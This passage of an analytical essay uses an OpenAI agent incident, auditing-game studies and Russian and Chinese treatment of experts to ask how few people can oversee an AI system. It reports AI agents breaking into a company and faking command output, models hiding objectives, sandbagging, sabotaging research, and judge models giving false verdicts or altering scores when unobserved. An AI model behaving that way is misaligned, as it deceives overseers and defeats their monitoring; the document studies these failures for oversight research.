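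The two accounts also differ about the records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to falsify what the agents had done affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The outsiders found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a command appear to do something other than what it did. These were small and obvious tests, and the two statements may refer to different records. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report could easily conclude that the agents had never altered a record that people later relied on. Independent judgment was useful even though the company was cooperating.

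The outsiders had much less opportunity to check what OpenAI's staff had done. OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material the outsiders examined dated from July 7 or later. Their seven agreed questions were about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. The May sightings, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the way the company had investigated were out of scope. The account of who at OpenAI knew what therefore rests on the word of the company and advisers it engaged. On September 9 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested.

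The investigators spoke with nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth and describe the company's researchers as forthcoming. But they could not query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either, and they had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, apart from a general description of the terms of the work. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

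Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that concern about relations with AI companies influenced some of their choices while drafting and negotiating the text, though they stand by their conclusions. METR depends on those relations, and they knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. A ruler's outside evaluators would presumably feel the same pressure to preserve good relations, and they would fear worse consequences than losing an invitation.

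The three had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. They describe these AI analysts as often unreliable. The analysts made errors that took some time to catch and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigators and the system under investigation may have shared a blind spot. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but cannot rule it out. Some misunderstandings lasted a long time. Until their third visit, for example, they thought an important agent's name referred to a phase of the agents' project.

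Without the AI analysts, reading all 1,300 transcripts would be roughly a month's work for 400 people. This assumes that each transcript contains 750,000 words, which is probably too low, and that a person reads 250 words a minute. At that rate, one transcript would take 50 hours and all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days could read about three transcripts.

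Reading a random sample would be more realistic. Agents had altered some of the output in about 7% of the transcripts, so a random sample of three would have about a 20% chance of including at least one of these. Thirty people could read about thirty transcripts in the same six days, which would raise the chance to almost 90%. But if the crucial evidence were in just one of the 1,300 transcripts, even thirty people would have only about a 2% chance of reading it.

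So ten times as many investigators would have helped a great deal with common misbehaviour but very little with rare misbehaviour. Finding the rare kind seems to require automated search. Extra people could then check more of what the software reported, preferably with help from a model other than the one under investigation.

The inquiry also depended on people inside OpenAI. Its researchers explained how they had assembled the data, which helped the outside investigators see what was missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators substantially revised their report. A much larger group of outsiders might have done worse than these three without anyone to explain the records.

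### The three dismissals

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak studied whether people can still monitor a model's written reasoning, Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni tested models for misalignment.

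When the news came out, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures and had broken the trust that its work depended on. On October 9 it added that a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company did not disclose the specific violations, but it said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

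The three former employees describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring.

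On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three bodies with responsibility for safety at OpenAI. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that until the previous week staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on the expertise of independent organisations. They fear that the dismissals, and what the company said about them, have made their former colleagues afraid to do these things. They also deny being the source of a leak to *The Information*, which had published an article on September 1 about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it.

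Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. The three say they followed the working norms of the time, and that nobody can be sure what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month can get people dismissed the next. An outsider would need to see the rules and the information the three handled to judge between them.

A company in OpenAI's position has good reasons to enforce its rules on information. Its safety staff know about unreleased models and their weaknesses, and an outside evaluator may also work with its competitors. An employee can also break such a rule with good intentions. But someone whose job is to help an outside investigator has to share sensitive information all the time, so an employer who wanted to fire that person could easily find a violation.

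The claim about fear could be true even if the dismissals were justified, since a justified dismissal can still frighten people who don't know exactly what the offence was. But the evidence for the claim is weak, because it comes mainly from three people who had just left the company and had reason to be angry with it. Better evidence would be hard to get, because employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a reporter so. A fall in internal warnings would not settle the question either, since it could also mean that the company had fewer problems.

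Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost two people who had helped investigate its most serious known case of misbehaving AI. One of them probably knew better than almost anyone else at the company what METR had asked for and what it had received.

### METR's access after the dismissals

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended the work. On November 16 it named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement includes procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot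 with OpenAI*.

It is more doubtful whether these outsiders have enough access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he argues that the programme falls short of that promise.

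Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that the assessors have very narrow remits, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff message each other. She values conversations with employees because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. The August investigation supports her point, since the outsiders needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had selected the data.

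According to Apollo Research, OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo's assessors may talk. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee outside the list can therefore still take a concern to an assessor, but not without the company finding out. Someone who believed Korbak's account of his dismissal might well decide against it.

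OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

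These terms are probably still better than any a secret state programme would offer. If a head of state did admit an assessor, a list of approved employees would be an obvious way to limit what the assessor could learn, and he would have the same respectable reason for it as a company.

### How far the case resembles a ruler's

OpenAI does not control many of the people it has to deal with. Hugging Face could announce that someone had broken in without asking OpenAI's permission. The press found out about the dismissals, and the three former employees could publish their own accounts. Members of Congress also wrote to Altman. The letter from Representative Casar's office criticizes OpenAI for failing to detect the incident for several days and for not having released the relevant logs, and it calls for oversight hearings. Anthropic, a competitor, searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure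 and found break-ins of its own.

A head of state could prevent most of this. He could arrest the three researchers instead of dismissing them, and he might shut down a newspaper that wrote about them. His officials could also classify the records so that legislators couldn't request them. If OpenAI took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, a ruler's security service might well take longer, or never find out.

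In other ways, the case supports the argument less than it first seems to. The people who noticed the misbehaviour still worked at OpenAI when they saw it, and nobody had shut them out. The company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni about ten weeks after it had linked its agents to the break-in, so their dismissal cannot explain why it missed the earlier signs. At most, the dismissals could make the next warning less likely. The case is good evidence that a warning can fail even when many capable people are there to give it, but it does not show that secrecy caused this failure.

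It even partly supports the opposite view. If the same five people had seen the agents' behaviour in May, June and July, they might have recognised the pattern that a much larger organisation missed. A ruler's small circle could have the same advantage, but only if he let its members tell each other what they had seen.

A secret programme would also find it hard to confirm the connection the way OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the credentials they had found, and the two companies compared evidence. A security service whose AI had broken into a foreign company's systems would be very reluctant to ask that company what it had found.

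## An experiment in which four teams searched for a hidden objective

Nobody knows how much the outside investigators missed at OpenAI, because nobody has a complete list of what there was to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to people who don't know what the fault is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, and four teams tried to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

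### What the model concealed

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the chatbot may learn to add chocolate to dishes where people don't want it. The hidden objective in the experiment was to exploit quirks like this one and hide the fact.

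Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model and, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks and colleagues made the original. Marks and colleagues first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models. They then trained it on answers that exploited the quirks, and rewarded it for exploiting them and for hiding its aim. They left five quirks out of this second stage as a test, because a model would exploit those five only if it had learned the general aim rather than memorised a list of tricks. The rebuilt model did exploit the five quirks.

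The model's secrecy followed from its aim of getting high scores. According to the invented documents, reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a chatbot's behaviour, so confessing would lower the model's score.

### Why access may matter more than headcount

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later set of tests, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team limited to questions and answers did not. The training data probably helped because the documents that had taught the model about the quirks still existed, even though Marks and colleagues had taught it not to confess.

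Adding people to the fourth team would probably not have helped if they had all kept asking the same kinds of question. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated questioner interrogate the rebuilt model 100 times, and it got almost no confessions, even in a version of the test where the questioner was given the secret beforehand. But they did find a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it exploited various quirks, such as by recommending a film or writing a whole number with a needless decimal point. They didn't run a contest, so they don't know whether a team would have understood what the pattern meant.

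Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference was due to access. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. With three successes in four, the 95% confidence interval for the usual success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

The experiment illustrates why several independent attempts help. An organisation that had commissioned all four teams would have learned about the objective even though one team failed. A ruler who allowed only one team, and limited it to asking questions because he feared a leak, would have relied on the team that failed.

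A team can have good access to AI models and still judge them wrongly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which a team of three or four people tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team could examine the models' internal calculations and had 160 person-hours. It correctly identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and finished with two correct out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin would do on average.

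The opposing team had trained the honest models to behave oddly in harmless ways, which made them look guilty. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models can't establish how often such methods work. But the result suggests that two or three trusted engineers may not be enough, even if a ruler shows them everything.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on the fault. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of questions they could send it, and their computing power. More questions and computing power helped more than access to the internals when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had replaced the model's real answer with another one.

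Outsiders could therefore test a head of state's security system on enough invented cases to find out whether it flagged officers from one province more often than others, even if they knew nothing about how it worked.

### How well AI auditors do

A ruler who accepts all of this might still deny that he needs people. He could give the weights, the training data and the intercepted messages to an AI auditor, which has no career to protect and no contacts in the press. If that works, premise 5 of the argument is false, because the auditor makes up for the people he has lost.

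AI auditors seem to leak very little. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI assistant at an AI company finds that the company is misreporting a safety result. In nine of 260 runs, across 13 models, the assistant tried to send confidential information outside the company without permission. The researchers had revised the scenario to find bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A ruler could also keep his auditor off the internet.

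Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that searched for the same hidden objective as the four human teams. The agent could talk to the model, search the model's training data and examine its internals. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

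Four agents would have been enough to reach 42% if they had failed independently and someone had always recognised the right answer among their findings, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is about 43%. Anthropic needed many, which suggests that the agents often failed for the same reasons, or that some right answers were lost when their findings were combined. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so 42% may be too high.

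In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted a wider range of faults in 56 models. The 14 kinds included flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator identified the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models, and 58.0% of the time when it also had the best extra tool. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and taught the model to hide it. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

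The best tools in *AuditBench* sent the model many varied prompts, and did better than tools that read its internals. In Anthropic's earlier test, success had depended on reading the internals and searching the training data. So looking inside a model doesn't always help. The investigator in *AuditBench*, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes had the right evidence but failed to work out what it meant. A stronger model would probably do better.

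AI auditors compared better with human ones in a more recent study, partly because the humans did badly. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human researcher carry out AI safety experiments and sabotage some of them. They then gave the full records to 25 human auditors, who had 90 minutes for each record, help from AI models and permission to run their own experiments. On average, the human auditors fully identified 17% of the acts of sabotage. Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32% and GPT-6 Astra 26%, although neither could run experiments.

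The margins of error are wide enough to include no difference between people and AI, but the best models probably did better. On a score that gave half credit for partial answers, human auditors averaged 22% individually and reached 47% when Shenoy and colleagues combined the three to six audits of each record. Fable 5.1's score rose from 37% to 46% when they combined the results from two ways of running it. One AI model fully identified two acts of sabotage that no human had noticed.

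A ruler who replaced a few hurried human auditors with the best AI model might therefore do no worse, at least at finding this kind of fault. But he would still miss most of the sabotage, and he would lose the benefit of using both kinds of auditor.

### An auditor with the same faults

A ruler's auditor may well come from the same developer as the system it audits, because each additional supplier adds people who might leak information. The auditor and the system are then likely to share a blind spot.

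*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this distorts grading. An AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own developer or family. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it can't recognise a right answer that it would have got wrong. A ruler whose auditor is weaker than the system it examines could have both problems.

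Better models do not necessarily solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Reading a model's internal state instead of what it writes doesn't seem to help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which compared 15 models from five families, this method reduced the share of false claims that two models wrongly agreed on from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the reduction came from greater accuracy, and the remaining errors were at least as closely correlated as before.

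*Automating ML for Science* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. AI auditors from three developers re-examined 40 records of AI agents at work, looking for cheating. There was no sign that an auditor went easier on agents from its own family, and people who read a sample of 15 reports agreed with every verdict. The cheating was fairly obvious, though, and a shared blind spot matters most when the evidence is subtle.

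An auditor can also see a fault and cover it up. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, either to help with experiments designed to distress AI systems or to help maintain a system for watching citizens or classifying them politically. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no.

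When the researchers told the judge, Claude Mythos Preview, that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When they told it that developers would use a "yes" this way, its error rate fell to 16.7%. It sometimes acknowledged the right answer in its written reasoning before giving the wrong one.

In the first condition, models from other developers were wrong between 1% and 14% of the time. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, though the model then usually declined to answer in the required form.

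The head of state would consider it misbehaviour for a judge to protect a refusal to spy on citizens, even though many people would sympathise with the judge. This misbehaviour is especially relevant to him because his system is meant to sort people by loyalty. If the system covertly resisted this work, an auditor with the same values might resist it too, and tell him that the system was working properly.

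AI models may protect each other even when no such principle is at stake. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a study led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The researchers had not asked the AI critics in the study to protect other models, but some graded those models accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

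### Why somebody still has to judge the report

An auditor's success rate usually depends on somebody being able to recognise the right answer. In *AuditBench*, the investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and it succeeded if any of them matched the behaviour the researchers had planted. A ruler would get the same ten guesses without knowing which was right. The pooled scores in Shenoy and colleagues' study also depend on somebody being able to pick out the correct diagnoses from all the reports.

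False alarms make this harder. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if only one record in a hundred contained sabotage and human auditors performed as they had in the study, about 1.6% of the records the auditors flagged would contain sabotage. A ruler with no one to sort such warnings would soon stop reading them.

The clearest evidence that a person can catch what an AI auditor's summary and scores miss comes from a test of Anthropic's own auditing methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then read some of the transcripts with the most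 worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

The AI auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained other strange behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues think the auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the ones Anthropic sells. They also did not try to train the sabotaging models to avoid detection, so a real saboteur might have escaped both the auditor and Bowman.

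Lynch and colleagues' experiments with a full AI auditor suggest the same thing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately reported a model's refusal and then labelled the model as having complied. A ruler who asked only for the verdict would have missed the contradiction that a person reading the report would have caught. Outside investigators at OpenAI had a similar problem with their AI analysts, whose analyses often favoured whichever agent they covered.

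The auditors also need checking. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that professionals who worked with auditing agents wanted to know how reliable the agents were, whether their tests were up to date and whether they had begun to repeat themselves. Someone would need to know the system fairly well to answer those questions.

### How a ruler could make AI auditors work

The optimists' case can hold even if auditors sometimes fail. Anthropic summarises its essay *Putting up Bumpers* as arguing that even if nobody can solve alignment, people can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment. If auditors are cheap, a ruler can run many of them at every stage of development, and only one has to catch a fault before it does serious harm.

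A ruler could also measure how good his AI auditors are. Anthropic points out that human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts to produce reliable statistics. An AI auditor can repeat a test from the start hundreds of times. The ruler could plant faults in copies of his system, count how many each auditor finds, and replace any auditor that misses too many. He could use models from several developers, so that they are less likely to miss the same faults or protect each other. He could then have one trusted person read the worst transcripts, as Bowman did.

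This answer weakens the argument for having many informed people. One capable reader with AI auditors may well do better than thirty people without them. AI auditors are also improving quickly, so the human reader may not always add as much as Bowman did in January 2026.

But each part of the plan requires the ruler to give up some secrecy. To plant realistic faults, he needs engineers who can make his system misbehave without anyone noticing, and he has good reason to fear them. He may have to get some of his auditors from foreign developers, and he would reasonably worry that a foreign auditor had its own hidden loyalty. The tests also have to resemble real use, or the system may recognise them and behave well until they end. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored an AI auditor's tests by how hard they were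 to tell from real work. The score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. For the head of state's system, equally realistic material would include police reports and intercepted messages, which someone would have to see and prepare.

The plan also depends on the one trusted reader. If the ruler suspects this person, nobody else can tell him whether the auditors are right, and an auditor acting to protect the system would have to discredit only one person. The reader must also be willing to deliver bad news. Bowman's verdict on the three saboteurs included "Would try hard to block broad deployment". Giving such a verdict was part of the job at Anthropic, but an official who wrote the same about a ruler's list of suspected traitors might fear being accused of treason.

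## Arrests and travel limits among experts in Russia and China

Some governments already treat their own technical experts as possible traitors. Since 2022 Russia has prosecuted several of its leading aerodynamics researchers for treason, and China now requires some AI researchers to get permission before they go abroad. None of these cases involves a misbehaving AI, but they are evidence about premise 3, that a ruler who fears leaks will remove experts or cut them off. They suggest that he may do so even when he badly needs them.

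### The treason cases in Novosibirsk

The Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, Siberia, studies how air flows around very fast objects, including hypersonic ones, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In 2022 and 2023, the Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested three of its senior scientists: Anatoly Maslov; Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director; and Valery Zvegintsev, who had founded one of its laboratories. The FSB also arrested Vladislav Galkin, who taught at Tomsk Polytechnic University and had written papers with Shiplyuk and Zvegintsev. Most of the details below come from *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026), a review of the cases by T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science.

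| Scientist | Age at arrest | Arrest | Sentence | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslov | 75 | June 2022 | 14 years (May 2024) | In prison |
| Shiplyuk | 55 | August 2022 | 15 years (September 2024) | In a penal colony, working in a sewing shop |
| Zvegintsev | 79 | April 2023 | 12.5 years (May 2026) | Under house arrest, appeal pending |
| Galkin | 68 | By December 2023 | 12.5 years (May 2026) | Under house arrest, appeal pending |

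An appeal court began hearing the last two cases on October 29, 2026, but adjourned so doctors could examine Galkin, according to Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026). Both men deny the charges.

Russian courts hear treason cases in secret, so outsiders know only roughly what the charges are. Kommersant reports that the prosecution of Zvegintsev and Galkin may have started with an article on gas dynamics that they published in an Iranian journal. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason* reports that the institute's three scientists were accused of passing China classified data on missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. Shiplyuk called the accusation nonsensical and said the material he shared at a conference in Beijing was not classified. The human rights group Memorial thinks the real reason for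 his arrest was probably his part in a research project called Transhyberian.

T-invariant counts 11 physicists caught up in such cases since 2015, three of whom have died. The arrests have continued, and in July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher on treason charges, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

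### What colleagues said they could no longer do safely

In May 2023, after Zvegintsev's arrest, the institute's staff wrote in an open letter that three of their colleagues were in custody for giving talks at conferences abroad, publishing articles and joining international projects. The state judged the institute's work largely by how widely its scientists presented their results, so the scientists now risked prosecution for doing what their contracts rewarded.

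Before a scientist at a Russian institute travels abroad, the institute's security office, known as the first department, certifies that the scientist's materials contain no state secrets, according to Memorial. The staff wrote that their accused colleagues' work had passed such checks, but that investigators relied on other experts. They asked "Who are these experts?" and "What is their professional level?", according to The Moscow Times' *3 Russian Hypersonic Missile Scientists Jailed for Treason, Colleagues Say* (2023).

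If official clearance can't protect a scientist, his safest course is to say as little as possible to anyone. A group of young researchers from Novosibirsk tried to find out where the limits were. According to T-invariant, the Academy of Sciences helped them meet the regional FSB, which gave them no guidelines and told them something like "Just work well and don't do anything bad". The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also complained that the rules were unclear, though they were not imprisoned.

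The letter is also a rare example of experts warning an autocrat about the effect of his own security measures. The president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Kremlin officials had seen the appeal, "but the Russian special services are working". The letter is no longer on the institute's website. The staff saw the problem, understood it and reported it, but the last of the four steps failed because nobody with the power to act on their warning did so.

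It is harder to establish whether the arrests have driven young people away. The staff said in 2023 that they had, and that the break between generations of experts would gradually become irreversible. JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022) quotes a July 2022 letter in which the institute described an "unprecedented outflow of young scientists". But that letter came only weeks after the first arrest at the institute and a few months after the invasion of Ukraine, which gave young scientists other reasons to leave. T-invariant's source at the institute knows three young colleagues who left after the arrests and suspects there were many more. Shiplyuk's son also left, for a job in IT. These accounts are believable, but they come from people with a strong interest in the outcome, and nobody has published a count of departures.

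### Were the arrests about leaks?

Shiplyuk has written to the authorities from his penal colony to propose secret research centres where convicted scientists could work, like the *sharashkas*, the Soviet prison laboratories. Such centres might let the government use his knowledge with little risk of leaks, but his family sees no sign that anyone has taken up the proposal. He sews in the colony and has no access to scientific literature.

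One of his former colleagues told T-invariant that the Soviet KGB tried to stop secrets from getting out, whereas the FSB arrests scientists to meet targets. Ivan Pavlov, a lawyer who defends people accused of treason, thinks the FSB picks elderly scientists because they are easy to pressure.

If this is right, the cases are weaker evidence that rulers act out of fear of leaks. But they suggest that a ruler's experts can be at risk even if he isn't especially fearful, as long as his security officers advance their careers by finding traitors. An engineer who checks an AI system would be an easy target, since few judges could tell whether what he shared was secret.

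Some of the accused may well have passed secrets. Anatoly Gubanov, who led a department at an aerodynamics institute near Moscow, fully admitted his guilt and got 12 years. Alexander Kuranov, from St Petersburg, cooperated with investigators, testified against Maslov and got seven, although the legal minimum for treason is 12. Neither confession is strong evidence, because Gubanov's lawyer said investigators had put him under severe psychological pressure, and Kuranov stood to get a shorter sentence by testifying. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot compare what the two men said with the documents.

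Arresting an expert reduces the number of informed people even if he is guilty. Jailing a real spy protects any secrets he hasn't yet sold, which is a good reason to do it, but his employer still loses his knowledge.

### What dismissals cost German science

Nobody has measured how much the Novosibirsk arrests harmed Russia. The best estimates of what a state loses by removing scientists are based on Nazi Germany. A law of April 1933 allowed the government to dismiss Jewish and politically suspect civil servants, including university staff. Roughly one in seven of the country's academic physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some other departments lost nobody.

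The economist Fabian Waldinger used this unevenness as something close to an experiment. The number of people a department lost depended on who happened to work there, not on whether its research was already getting better or worse, so he could compare departments that had lost many scientists with those that had lost few. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), he followed science departments at German and Austrian universities from 1926 to 1980, and compared the effects of losing scientists with the effects of losing buildings when the Allies bombed the same universities.

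When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its research output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, that would move a department ranked 50th out of 100 down to about 58th. The drop was still visible in 1980, nearly half a century later. Output fell by only about 0.05 standard deviations when a department lost 10% of its buildings, and it later recovered. The departments that lost their most eminent scientists suffered most, partly because eminent scientists attract other good ones.

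Waldinger's earlier paper, *Quality Matters* (2010), helps to explain how losing good professors harms doctoral students. When the quality of a mathematics department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. This fits what the Siberian scientists wrote about broken continuity between generations.

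But in *Peer Effects in Science*, from 2012, he found that scientists who kept their posts published just as much after losing colleagues, even very good ones, in their own department. This counts against the view that people do worse work when fewer colleagues are around to check it. Publications are a poor measure of checking, though, because a paper with an uncaught mistake counts as much as a paper without one.

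The comparison with a ruler's AI staff is loose. The Nazis dismissed people mostly for their ancestry and politics rather than for fear of leaks. Waldinger measured new research, and a department can produce less of it and still notice that a machine has gone wrong. His results are most relevant to replacing lost staff. A ruler who dismisses four of the nine people who understand his system loses 44% of them, far more than most German departments lost, and may find that able people don't want the vacant jobs.

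### Russia still has the missiles

None of this has stopped Russia from building advanced weapons. It has used hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, as Mark Trevelyan of Reuters notes in a report on the May 2026 verdict. A week after that verdict, officials told President Putin that a test of the Sarmat, a new intercontinental missile that can carry hypersonic gliders, had succeeded.

This is good evidence that a state can jail several of its leading experts in a field without quickly losing its abilities in it. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because the missiles now in use are based on research from years or decades ago, some of it by the people now in prison. If the German pattern holds, the damage will appear in weapons that today's students would have designed. Three arrests are also a small loss for a whole institute, even if one of those arrested was its director.

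The scientists in Novosibirsk were not responsible for monitoring a weapon for faults, either. According to the physicist Andrey Tsaturyan, Shiplyuk's most cited papers are basic science not directly connected to any particular aircraft. The arrests therefore probably had little effect on the number of people who understand any missile Russia has already deployed, but they reduced the number who could join that group later.

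Courts usually jail people as soon as they convict them of treason, so Pavlov was astonished that Zvegintsev and Galkin went home. He suspects that some officials have begun to wonder whether they are prosecuting the right people. Another possible reason is that Zvegintsev is 82 and Galkin is ill.

### Chinese AI researchers who need permission to travel

China's restrictions are more relevant here because they apply to people who build AI and their stated purpose is to prevent leaks. China has tightened them in steps.

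In March 2025 the Chinese government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, fearing that they would leak data or be recruited by American companies, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Some had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

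According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, new Chinese investment rules have limited companies' ability to send technical staff to work abroad since July 1. Since September 15, the government has also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

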